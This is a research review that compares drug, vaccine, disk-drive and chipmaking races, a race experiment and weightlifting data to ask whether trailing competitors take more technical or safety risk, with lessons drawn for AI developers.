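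Most drug candidates fail. Companies announce many of these failures but also let many projects lapse quietly. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) reports that about 32 percent of projects that start Phase II go on to Phase III, and 16 percent win approval in the United States. Companies still have a strong reason to be early, because waiting to see how rivals do uses up time on their patents. The reward for success is also large. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2026) estimates from stock prices that a drug developed by a smaller firm is worth $2.16 billion on average. Before human trials begin, its average net value is only $50 million, after allowing for risk and delay.

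No company can sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trials. A trailing company can still take as much technical risk as its budget allows, but it can't skip much safety testing. Drug races are therefore a better test of the gambling models than of the models in which developers cut precautions.

### Do drug companies race at all?

If drug companies race, each company should spend more on research when its rivals do. If there is only one prize, a rival's success should also leave less for everyone else to discover. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested both predictions with confidential data from ten large companies on narrowly defined research programmes over almost two decades.

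In a chapter of Sussex and Marchant's *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1999), Cockburn writes that these companies did about a quarter of the world's drug research. A programme's spending in one year depended almost entirely on its spending the year before. Cockburn and Henderson's original paper found a weak correlation with rivals' spending, but the correlation disappeared once they accounted for new scientific opportunities that attracted all the companies at once.

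Drug companies benefited from their rivals' success. Cockburn and Henderson measured productivity as important patents per research dollar, and found that a company whose rivals were 10 percent more productive than average was itself about 2 percent more productive. Laggards therefore seem to learn something from leaders, but not nearly enough to catch up by learning alone. Size also helped. A company with twice as many programmes as one of the least diversified companies got about 20 percent more patents per research dollar, because discoveries in one programme were useful in others.

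These results count against the simplest kind of race, in which everyone speeds up together, but they don't rule out strategic behaviour. Cockburn points out that a large head start could make rivals give up, as in the patent-race models, and companies' spending would then be uncorrelated too. The study also covers only the search for promising compounds. Companies may behave differently in clinical trials, where each decision costs more.

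### Small firms and weak candidates

Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with early-stage firms, which had annual revenues of $30 million or less and often only one candidate. They also split the early-stage firms by whether they had less or more than $30 million in cash. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

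| | Established companies | Early-stage firms with little cash | Early-stage firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Share that started Phase II within two years | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| Share of those that started Phase III within three more years | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Share of all candidates that reached Phase III this way | 16% | 13% | 2% |

Early-stage firms as a group moved 61 percent of their candidates into Phase II, where tumours shrank in about 6 percent of patients, compared with 12 percent for established companies. Although the early-stage firms advanced more candidates at first, the share they got to Phase III was only half that of the established companies.

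This looks like the gambling that the contest models predict for a trailing player, but Guedj and Scharfstein have a different explanation. In their model, managers go ahead with Phase II when

pX − I + b ≥ A

Here p is the chance of success, X the payoff from success, I the cost of the trial and A what the firm could get by abandoning the candidate. The managers' private benefit from continuing the project, such as keeping their jobs, is b. Suppose the trial costs $24 million, success is worth $200 million and the abandoned candidate is worth nothing. Shareholders would want at least a 12 percent chance of success. Managers who value continuing the project at $10 million would accept 7 percent.

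Two findings support this explanation. First, early-stage firms do not appear to have been trying long shots for bigger prizes, which should have made their drugs more novel or better sellers. Their candidates were about as novel as those of established companies, measured by how many earlier cancer drugs worked in the same way. The drugs they launched sold about half as much in their third year, although there were only seven of them, and established companies have larger sales forces. Second, the firms with more cash advanced the most candidates and had the worst results, whereas desperate firms should gamble most when they are nearly broke. A firm with little cash had to persuade investors to pay for the next trial, and investors were presumably reluctant to fund a weak drug.

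Part of the difference may come from the drug candidates. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009), an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that companies choose which compounds to advance for commercial as well as scientific reasons. A simple comparison of success rates therefore reflects both the quality of a firm's science and its willingness to proceed. Guedj and Scharfstein controlled for Phase I results, but those results predicted little.

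The lesson for a trailing AI developer is that persisting with a risky project is different from choosing a good gamble. A developer with plenty of cash and only one research programme may keep funding that programme even after the evidence suggests it will probably fail.

### When a rival's drug fails

A rival's failure could encourage a trailing firm, because it has one fewer competitor, or discourage it, because the same idea may not work for anyone. Krieger separated these effects using 10,639 Phase II projects from 1997 to 2014, each of which tested one drug against one disease. Two projects shared a technology if their drugs acted on the same biological target in the same way.

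On average, companies abandoned 1.2 percent of projects each quarter. After a rival's drug using the same technology failed against the same disease, that rate rose by 109 percent for the next six months. It rose by 17 percent if the failed drug used the same technology against a different disease. If the failed drug used a different technology against the same disease, the rate didn't change on average, but companies with few competitors became more likely to continue.

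In 2018, a cancer drug from Incyte that blocked an enzyme called IDO failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of an IDO drug it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

The pattern fits Cabral's model, in which a laggard that follows the leader's research path has little chance of changing the gap. A leader's failure helps a laggard mainly if the laggard has taken a different path. Krieger found that a project's reaction to a rival's failure depended less on whether it was behind the rival than on whether the two shared a technology. Projects that had entered Phase II after the failed rival reacted much like those that had entered before it, and if anything those that entered before reacted more strongly.

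Companies also seem to take more technical risk when they expect to learn from others. Projects with more than five rivals using the same technology were about 24 percent more likely to end at any given time, which suggests that companies had started weaker projects because they expected to learn from their rivals' results. AI developers rarely announce failed training runs, so a trailing developer may spend months on an approach that the leader has already abandoned.

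### When a rival pulls ahead

Since 2012 the FDA has given a "breakthrough" designation to drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. These drugs get more help from the agency and are more likely to be approved, so a designation suddenly puts other companies working on the same disease further behind.

*Competition and Executive Compensation* (Garfinkel, Hammoudeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how drug companies respond to the announcement of a rival's breakthrough drug. In the following year, the companies whose share prices fell most after the announcement gave their chief executives more stock options, which pay off if the share price rises but can't lose more than their own value if it falls. These companies also became more likely to start new drug projects, many of which required an unfamiliar technology or long development. When the study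 grouped companies by technology, only those using a different technology from the breakthrough drug responded this way.

This is fairly good evidence that falling behind leads companies to take more technical risk, because the FDA's decision didn't depend on how the rivals paid their executives. It's weaker evidence that the options caused the risk-taking, and Garfinkel and colleagues don't claim to have established that. It also doesn't show that the gambles succeed. A new drug can take 5 to 20 years to win approval, so many of the projects started after 2012 are still unfinished.

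Companies that fall behind don't always try to catch up. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh's *Competition and Innovation Revisited* examines projects that were already in Phase II when a rival's drug received a breakthrough designation. These projects became more likely to reach Phase III if few companies were working on the disease, and less likely if many were. Projects that shared a technology with the breakthrough drug were more likely to advance regardless of how many companies were working on the disease.

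The rivals also generally bought fewer companies and saved more cash. Those that already sold a drug for the disease instead made more acquisitions, spent their cash and borrowed more. In this case, the companies with an existing business to protect took more financial risk.

Most drug research stays close to proven ideas. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets* (2026) counts 37 biological targets with at least 50 drugs each. These are about 2 percent of all targets under study but account for roughly a quarter of all drugs in development. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (2025), Frankel, Krieger and colleagues suggest this is partly because a drug resembling earlier ones is easier to evaluate. They also find that novel drugs are more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs.

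On a target with 50 drugs, almost every company is behind another. This crowding suggests that trailing doesn't always lead to novelty. A company can make money with the fourth or fifth drug of its kind, so it doesn't need to gamble on being first. Under Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler's contest model, caution and imitation are the better strategies in this situation.

### COVID-19 vaccines

When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, four companies dominated the vaccine business: GSK, Merck, Pfizer and Sanofi. Moderna, in the United States, and BioNTech, in Germany, had never brought a product to market. In 2019 Merck spent almost $10 billion on research of all kinds, about 20 times as much as Moderna.

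Moderna and BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The method was unproven, and no regulator had ever approved an mRNA vaccine, but it was fast because a developer can design the vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence without growing the virus. Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose on 16 March, about nine weeks after the virus's genome was published.

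Both companies' vaccines entered their final trials on 27 July. BioNTech's trial had about 44,000 volunteers and Moderna's about 30,000, and both vaccines prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic cases. Britain authorised BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December, and the United States authorised both later that month. Merck gave up its two candidates in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses. Sanofi and GSK, which used a more familiar technology, had to reformulate their joint vaccine and didn't win European approval until November 2022.

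Technical risk therefore changed the order of finish, but the two newcomers needed help to overcome their resource deficit. The US government committed almost $1 billion to developing Moderna's vaccine and ordered $1.5 billion worth of doses before the final trial had produced results. Germany gave BioNTech up to €375 million. Pfizer, one of the four dominant companies, finished first by partnering with BioNTech. It shared the costs, ran the large trial and made many of the doses.

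The money let the developers take a large financial risk. They overlapped stages that companies usually run one after another, and made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This saved months without skipping the large trial. If a vaccine had failed, they would have thrown the doses away, and governments would have borne much of the loss.

The developers did take some extra safety risk. For emergency authorisation, the FDA required them to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, less than it expects for full approval. But the same rule applied to everyone, so it gave neither newcomer an advantage over the established companies. It may have affected which newcomer was authorised first. BioNTech gave its two doses three weeks apart and Moderna four, so BioNTech's volunteers could complete the two months a week sooner. The US authorised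 BioNTech's vaccine exactly a week before Moderna's.

Drug companies can sometimes save time without lowering safety standards. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, reports a study that credits the FDA's breakthrough programme with doing this. For cancer drugs, Garfinkel and colleagues cite a median of 5.2 years between the application to start human trials and approval with the breakthrough designation, compared with 7.1 years without it. Some of that gap probably exists because the FDA picks unusually promising drugs for the programme.

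Russia's Sputnik V vaccine is the clearest case of a developer taking more safety risk. Russia registered it on 11 August 2020, after trials in 76 people, and began the large trial the following month. The state-run Gamaleya Institute made the vaccine by using modified cold viruses to carry a coronavirus gene into cells. It had already made an Ebola vaccine in a similar way, so its technical risk was probably lower than that of the mRNA companies.

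Only 40 of those 76 people had received both doses. If none of 40 people suffers a particular harm, one can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about 7 percent of recipients. For the roughly 15,000 people who received Moderna's vaccine in its final trial, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.02 percent. Even trials of that size missed some rare harms, such as the heart inflammation that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause in young men.

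Russia accepted more safety risk by registering Sputnik V before its large trial had reported results, but this gave it little lead in mass vaccination. It registered the vaccine 16 weeks before Britain authorised BioNTech's, yet Moscow opened its mass vaccination campaign on 5 December, only three days before Britain gave its first doses. Production had been slow, and early registration did not speed it up. The large trial later reported 91.6 percent effectiveness, although outside scientists questioned the data. By the end of 2022, neither the World Health Organization nor the European Union's regulator had approved the vaccine.

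Moderna and BioNTech alone are a poor guide to the odds of a technical gamble. CureVac, another German mRNA company with public funding, used a different form of mRNA, and its vaccine was only 48 percent effective in its large trial. CureVac withdrew it in October 2021. Moderna and BioNTech had also worked on mRNA for about a decade before the pandemic, and they took most of their technical risk long before anyone knew there would be a race. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether a laggard can find a new method after falling behind.

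### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The early-stage firms in the cancer study were small, inexperienced and behind, and their managers had personal reasons to continue, so it's hard to tell which of these made them advance weak drugs. Krieger compared earlier and later entrants, which comes closer to isolating the effect of position in the race, and found little difference. In the breakthrough studies, companies do respond to falling behind, but their response depends on their technology and on how many others are in the market.

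Drug companies also have less to fear from coming second. Another chapter in Sussex and Marchant's book covers 19 classes of drugs in Britain, in which 81 later products joined the 19 originals. By the 1990s, 70 percent of new follower drugs were priced no higher than the market leader. Their makers had to compete on price but still found it worthwhile to enter.

In the same book, the economist John Sutton explains why no drug company dominates the industry. A better ulcer drug doesn't attract people who need aspirin, so a company that outspends its rivals can win only one small market at a time. Sutton contrasts this with large passenger jets, where a better aircraft can take customers from every rival. General-purpose AI seems closer to jets, because a better model can outperform its rivals at many tasks. A trailing AI developer would then have more reason to gamble than a trailing drug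 company, and a richer leader would have more to gain from outspending it.

Drug development differs most from the AI race models in who is harmed by a failure. An unsafe drug harms patients and ruins its maker's investment, while rivals lose little beyond their confidence in similar drugs. Drug companies almost never face a shared disaster like the one in those models, so their record can't show whether fear of one would restrain a trailing AI developer.

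## Evidence from chipmaking and computer hardware

Computer hardware is more like passenger jets than drugs, because one better product can win much of the market. Hardware makers therefore have more reason than drugmakers to race for first place. The best-documented example is the hard disk drive, which stores data on spinning magnetic disks. Its makers competed mainly to fit more data into less space. Of the 171 companies that made hard drives between 1956 and 1998, only 20 were still making them in 1998.

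### Which disk-drive makers innovated

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that disk drive makers behind the technological leader innovated more than the leader. This held after controlling for technological opportunity, difficulty raising money, and companies entering and leaving the industry. The effect was weaker for companies that made drives for their own computers, and when many new companies were entering. In both situations a company has less reason to respond to a particular rival, so the difference suggests that the other companies were racing.

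The companies just behind the leader were the most likely to move up, and larger makers were especially likely to adopt new technology. Lerner's result is therefore much better evidence about close rivals than about a small company far behind. It also concerns how much companies innovated, whereas theorists such as Cabral and Anderson predict how much risk companies take.

Product cycles may explain part of the pattern. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suarez and Utterback, 1996) reports that a drive design lasted about 30 months on average until the mid-1980s. A company that had just taken the lead was therefore unlikely to release another improvement the next year, while its rivals were due for one.

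*Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, which covers 1965 to 1998, also found that the leader in one year was less likely to innovate in the next than the companies right behind it. But overall, storage density seemed to grow by random percentages, which favours the leader on average but means that companies close together can change places by chance. Suppose two companies' densities grow equally fast on average, and their yearly growth varies independently with a standard deviation of about 20 percent. A company whose rival is 10 percent ahead then has a 37 percent chance of leading a year later. If the rival's density is twice as high, the chance is below 1 percent after one year and about 11 percent after four.

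Established companies also had a reason to hold back, because a new drive would take sales from their existing ones. Igami (2013) used data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and found that established companies adopted new products later than newcomers, despite having lower costs and a strong motive to get in first. Fear of losing their own sales explained at least 51 percent of the delay. That fear probably matters less in AI, where the leading developers replace their own models every few months.

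Newcomers did best when the industry moved to a new generation of drives. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which tests a racing model on data from 1977 to 1997, finds that small companies sold their own products when they pioneered a generation or improved a young one. In mature generations, they licensed their inventions and the leaders stayed ahead.

By the 2000s, trailing hard drive makers were mostly disappearing. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, reports that the number of makers fell from ten to three in about a decade, and that industry experts described those that left as technological laggards. From 2005 to 2010, desktop drive makers with above-median capacity increased the capacity of their largest drive by an average of 124 gigabytes a quarter, compared with 99 for those below the median.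 For laptop drives, the figures were 76 and 40. Neither difference is statistically reliable, because results varied so much from quarter to quarter. Companies with larger drives would also gain more gigabytes even if every company improved by the same percentage. Still, Wu's figures show no sign that trailing companies were catching up.

### Mainframes and other industries

Khanna and Iansiti (1997), in *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D*, collected data inside every company in the world that made mainframes, the large computers that banks, governments and other big organisations use. They studied research that proceeds in stages, and found that companies with a larger market share or more resources set more aggressive targets for each stage.

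This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only laggards gamble. A company with more money can fund work toward an ambitious target and survive missing it. But the mainframe evidence is mixed. Doraszelski cites Khanna's earlier study of high-end computers, together with Lerner's study, as evidence that trailing companies try to catch up. Both findings could be true if laggards work hard to close the gap while richer companies aim for larger advances.

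A broader study suggests that falling behind has only a small effect on how much a typical company innovates. Keum's *Penalizing the Underdogs?* found that American companies that became laggards applied for 3.5 percent more patents. The increase disappeared in states whose courts had made it harder to dismiss employees, at various dates between 1973 and 2000. Laggards in those states produced fewer radical inventions in particular, hired fewer outside inventors, and dismissed fewer of their own. A laggard that wants to try something new apparently needs different people as well as a willingness to take risks.

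### Which bets let newcomers survive

Christensen and colleagues worked from an almost complete list of disk-drive makers, including those that failed. They count all 17 companies in business in 1976 as having failed or been acquired by 1990, although IBM continued until it sold its drive business in 2002. Another 124 companies entered, and 100 of those also failed.

The newcomers' chances depended on their choice of technology and market. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Christensen, which found that 65 percent of companies that took proven technology into a new market succeeded, compared with 38 percent of those that took new technology into a new market. Only 11 percent of companies that entered an established market succeeded, whether their technology was new or proven.

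Christensen and colleagues' own analysis supports the view that entering new markets helped. A company that rearranged existing parts into a new kind of drive, and sold it to new customers, had a 64 percent chance of failing in its sixth year, compared with 83 percent for an otherwise similar company. Using new components made no significant difference to the chance of failing. Established companies were good at adopting new components, even radically new ones, so a newcomer with a better component had little protection from these competitors.

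Size helped more. A company selling $150 million of drives a year had about a 40 percent chance of failing in its seventh year, compared with over 80 percent for one selling $30 million. Size could partly be a result of success, since companies with good products sell more.

These are survival rates, so they overstate how often newcomers took the lead. The newcomers' route may also be too slow to work during an AI takeoff. A disk-drive company could grow for several years in a market the leaders ignored before challenging them, but an AI developer would not have that long if its rival needed only 18 months to finish a takeoff.

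### Samsung's bet on memory chips

A chip can contain billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Companies usually name a manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, or billionths of a metre, though this length no longer matches any particular part of the chip. A smaller number normally means that more transistors fit in the same area, which makes the chip faster or lets it use less power. The *yield* is the share of finished chips that work. If it falls from 80 to 20 percent, each working chip costs four times as much to make.

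In 1983, Samsung decided to mass-produce dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is currently using. Japanese and American companies were several years ahead. Samsung licensed a design from the American company Micron, built a factory in about six months and began selling chips in 1984, shortly before prices fell by about 90%. Intel, an early leader in DRAM, left the business in 1985, but Samsung kept building factories even though it was losing money.

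The gamble was mainly financial. Profits from Samsung's other businesses, which ranged from televisions to insurance, covered the losses, and the South Korean government helped its large companies borrow. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan then pushed up the price of Japanese chips. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. The next year it started making memory on 200-millimetre wafers, while most rivals still used 150-millimetre ones. The larger wafers have 78 percent more area for chips, but the equipment was expensive and less proven.

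Samsung therefore overtook its rivals about nine years after its decision. It started far behind in knowledge and experience but had access to a great deal of money, so its success doesn't show that a trailing company with weaker finances can win by spending more than it can afford.

Other memory companies made similar bets and failed. Hyundai also entered in 1983, merged with LG's chip business in 1999, and survived only because creditors rescued it in the early 2000s. Several Taiwanese companies borrowed heavily to expand and never came close to the lead. In the downturn that began in 2007, Samsung, by then the rich leader, could keep investing while weaker rivals ran out of cash. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009, and Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012.

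Hyundai's old chip business, now called SK hynix, first passed Samsung in DRAM revenue in early 2025. In 2013 it had introduced high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips so that a processor can get data from them faster. The market stayed small for years, until AI processors created enormous demand. SK hynix's technical bet succeeded, but the company was also lucky to have the product ready when demand arrived, and Samsung had been slow to get its own version approved by Nvidia, the largest customer.

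### How Intel lost its lead

For decades Intel made the world's most advanced processors. In 2012 it began selling chips with a new kind of transistor, the FinFET, in which the channel that carries current stands up like a fin. The gate, which switches the current on and off, covers three sides of the fin and so controls the current better. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips other companies design, didn't produce FinFETs in volume until 2015, about three years after Intel.

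Intel then tried to do too much at once. For its 10-nanometre process, due around 2016, it planned to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, compared with the traditional doubling. It also introduced new metals for some of the wiring and moved electrical contacts on top of the transistors to save space.

The hardest part was lithography, projecting a pattern onto the wafer with light. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light can print much finer patterns than older ones, but they weren't ready for mass production, so Intel had to build up its finest patterns in several steps, which added chances for error. If a chip has ten critical layers and each patterning step spoils 2 percent of chips, 82 percent survive with one step per layer but only 45 percent survive with four.

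Each new feature also made a delay more likely. If four features each had an independent 80 percent chance of working on schedule, all four would work on schedule only 41 percent of the time. Intel sold a few 10-nanometre processors in 2018 but didn't reach large volumes until 2019. Its chief executive at the time, Bob Swan, conceded that the target had been too aggressive.

TSMC took smaller steps, introducing a 10-nanometre process in 2017 and a 7-nanometre process in 2018. The 7-nanometre process fit about as many transistors into the same area as Intel's 10-nanometre one. Its first version used older lithography machines, and TSMC introduced EUV a year later for only a few layers. By 2020, TSMC was mass-producing 5-nanometre chips, and Intel had announced another delay to its next process.

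So Intel lost its lead because of its own gamble. In the contest models, a leader usually has more to lose from a gamble than a laggard does, but Intel had succeeded with ambitious processes before and probably underestimated the risk. As in Khanna and Iansiti's mainframe study, the stronger company set the more aggressive target.

Intel's failure mattered more because TSMC was ready to benefit. TSMC more than doubled its capital spending in 2010, when the world economy was still recovering from a recession, and then grew with the smartphone market. By the middle of the decade, it was spending about as much as Intel on factories and equipment. TSMC had been cautious about technology but had taken a considerable financial risk, and by the time it overtook Intel, it had little resource deficit left.

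### Two attempts to overtake TSMC

For many years the whole chip industry followed one roadmap to each new process. More recently, Intel, Samsung and TSMC have increasingly chosen their own paths, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Intel Vs. Samsung Vs. TSMC* describes. In Cabral's model, such differences give a laggard more opportunity to narrow the gap with the leader, but also to widen it.

Samsung trailed TSMC in making processors for other companies. In June 2022 it became the first company to mass-produce chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel. This reduces the current that leaks when the transistor is off. TSMC kept the familiar FinFET design for its own 3-nanometre process, which entered mass production about six months later.

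Samsung was first with the new transistor but had trouble making enough working chips. Press reports in 2024 put the yield of the second version of its 3-nanometre process as low as 20 percent. Apple, Nvidia and other large customers chose TSMC for their most advanced chips. In early 2025, even Samsung's own flagship phone used a TSMC-made processor in every country where it was sold. By then, Samsung's share of the market for making other companies' chips had roughly halved in three years.

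Samsung's early experience with gate-all-around transistors may still prove useful. In July 2025, the company signed a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla, using a later process with the same kind of transistor. But by then TSMC was about to introduce gate-all-around transistors too, and Samsung had lost much of its head start.

Intel made the other attempt after it had itself fallen behind. Its 18A process introduces two major changes at once: gate-all-around transistors and backside power. Chips normally have their power and signal wires on the same side. Moving the power wires to the back leaves more room for both, but the manufacturer must thin the wafer and work on its other side.

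If two independent changes each have an 80 percent chance of working on schedule, there is a 64 percent chance that both will. Intel reduced the risk of combining changes by first testing backside power with an older transistor, so its engineers could tell which change had caused a fault. TSMC separated the changes further by starting mass production of chips with gate-all-around transistors in late 2025 without backside power, which it planned to add in a later process.

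Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2024 that he had bet the whole company on the 18A process. Intel's manufacturing business lost about $13 billion that year, and Gelsinger left in December. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, largely in exchange for subsidies it had already promised.

Intel began selling laptop processors made with 18A in January 2026, so the process works. In late 2025, however, its finance chief had said that yields were high enough to supply customers but too low for satisfactory profits. TSMC's rival process was in mass production by then and, according to outside estimates, fitted more transistors into the same area. The gamble had brought Intel much closer to TSMC and put it ahead in backside power, but it had not restored Intel's overall lead or attracted large outside customers for 18A.

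### Advanced chips without the newest machines

SMIC, China's largest maker of processors for other companies, can't buy EUV machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and builds up fine patterns in several steps, as Intel did.

In August 2023, the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, about five years after TSMC had started mass-producing such chips. In late 2025, another Huawei phone contained a more advanced SMIC chip, which outside analysts judged less dense than the 5-nanometre chips TSMC had put into production in 2020. SMIC had therefore kept advancing but, at least by this measure, had not gained much on TSMC.

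The main cost is money. Press reports in early 2024 put SMIC's prices for advanced chips 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, and its yields far below. TSMC had already shown that 7-nanometre chips were possible without EUV, which reduced the technical risk. Huawei and the Chinese government were willing to pay more for a domestic supply, so SMIC is a good example of a laggard whose backers have reasons to fund it even if it stays behind.

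### How often the order changed

| Gamble | Who took it | Main risk | Main cost | Did the order change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM factories, from 1983 | Samsung, as laggard | Financial | Years of losses | Yes, by 1992 |
| High-bandwidth memory, from 2013 | SK hynix, as laggard | Technical | Years of low demand | Yes, in 2025 |
| 10-nanometre process | Intel, as leader | Technical | About three years' delay | Yes, TSMC took the lead |
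| 3-nanometre process | Samsung, as laggard | Technical | Low yields and lost customers | No |
| 18A process | Intel, as laggard | Technical and financial | Losses of billions of dollars | Not by early 2026 |
| Chips without EUV | SMIC, as laggard | Mostly financial | High prices and low yields | No |

Two of the five gambles by laggards led to overtaking. The one technical gamble by a leader let a rival take the lead. SK hynix succeeded partly because Samsung was slow, so leaders' errors contributed to at least two of the three changes of leader. The laggards that benefited from those errors had spent years building the ability to take advantage of them.

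These six cases can't show how often gambles work, because people remember successful gambles and spectacular failures better than ordinary failures. If 10 of 100 gambles succeed, and people remember all the successes but only one in nine of the failures, half the gambles they remember will be successes. The table also leaves out the companies that gave up. More than 20 companies made the most advanced processors and other logic chips of the early 2000s, but by the 2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing at the frontier.

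This problem affects the disk-drive record much less, because the record includes almost every company. Nearly all the companies making disk drives in 1976 lost their place, so being established gave them little lasting protection. But about four in five later entrants had also failed by around 1990. As in the earlier example with five laggards, a leader can be in danger even when each challenger will probably fail.

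Leaders' errors may be overrepresented too. Intel's 10-nanometre delay is famous because Intel had been ahead for so long, but a leader that introduces a good process on time gets little attention. TSMC has done that repeatedly since 2018, and each time its rivals have taken risks and failed to displace it.

When these gambles failed, shareholders, lenders, employees and sometimes taxpayers lost money, while rivals often gained customers. The hardware record, like the drug record, includes no gamble that risked a disaster for everyone.

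The successful bets also took a long time. Samsung took nine years to become the largest DRAM maker, and SK hynix's bet on stacked memory took about twelve years to put it ahead. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and bring up to full production, so a developer that starts one when a takeoff begins could easily get its first chips after the race is over. Borrowing to rent existing chips would be much faster, unless a richer leader had already reserved them.

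## Do those who are behind take more risk? Experiments, contests and AI developers

Companies that fall behind usually differ from the leader in other ways, such as size and experience, so the drug and hardware records can't show how much position alone affects the risks a company takes. In an experiment, researchers can give every competitor the same options and watch how their choices change as one pulls ahead. Sports come close to this, because everyone follows the same rules and the ranking can change within minutes.

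### An experiment framed as a technology race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to run rival companies in a race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units of money, and tied players split the prize.

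A winner who had taken unsafe steps could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 90 percent group, a winner who had taken unsafe steps a third of the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Even in that group, players had good reason to take an occasional unsafe step. If the race lasts nine rounds and the rival takes only safe steps, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who instead takes one unsafe step wins outright and can expect about 99 units, allowing for a 10 percent chance of a setback.

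Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions about the level of risk and about people's attitudes to risk before collecting their data, which supported neither set. Participants chose unsafe steps about as often at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race. A 10 percent group, added later, behaved somewhat differently, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to one figure caption, this group made fewer unsafe choices, but according to the regressions and the discussion, it made more.

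The evidence on position comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Exploring data in many ways is likely to turn up some patterns by chance, so these results need more caution than a confirmed prediction. When both players had just taken safe steps, the odds of an unsafe choice (the chance of choosing unsafe divided by the chance of choosing safe) were about 26 percent lower for each additional step of lead. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out what each player did in the first round (p = 0.113).

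The same regression implies that after a round in which both players had made unsafe choices, each additional step of lead was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of another unsafe choice, though this estimate is imprecise. Simpler regressions, which assume a lead has the same effect whatever the players have just done, show no significant effect of position. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

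The rival's last move was a better predictor of unsafe play. In the simpler regressions, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. But Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of analysis that allows each pair its own typical level of unsafe play. In that analysis, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

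Under the rules, only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone certain to lose could take unsafe steps without risking one. This gave players who were behind an extra reason to be unsafe, so it is a little surprising that position didn't have a clearer effect.

The risk was also private, because a setback cost the winner its earnings but took nothing from the rival. The experiment therefore can't test the prediction that a capable laggard will cut corners when a disaster would hit everyone. People might be more careful if they could ruin somebody else, or if they would still benefit when the leader won safely.

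Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members tend to copy successful strategies. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, players who were always unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At 90 percent, it was to start safe and then copy. The simulation matched the participants best when its players responded only weakly to their earnings, so it is weak evidence that people in the experiment worked out these strategies. But if developers copy one another's moves, a careful leader could make its rivals more careful too.

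### Weightlifters and other contestants

In weightlifting, each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts and must announce the weight before each attempt. Only the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts. A heavier weight adds more to the athlete's total, but the athlete is more likely to fail, so researchers can measure the risk an athlete chose separately from how well they performed.

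Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Weightlifters attempted heavier weights when they were behind, and the effect was largest in sixth place. In the preferred estimates, a weightlifter in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kilograms more than the same weightlifter would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates put the difference below 1 kilogram. The extra risk shrank further down the ranking and disappeared somewhere between eleventh and seventeenth place.

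Athletes seem to have responded to what they could win. Apart from the jump between first and second place, the largest increase in risk came between third and fourth, the cutoff for a medal. Athletes also announced 1.2 kilograms more when the competitor just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and 1.2 kilograms less in the opposite case.

It is harder to tell whether the extra risk helps. Each additional kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kilograms lowered it by about 2 points for an athlete in sixth place. A cautious athlete who cared only about the total weight lifted, not the ranking, would not take that gamble. But the estimates imply that, at any given weight, athletes were 11 to 13 points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that pressure hurts leaders' performance,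 since success rates also fell in prestigious competitions and when many rivals had similar scores.

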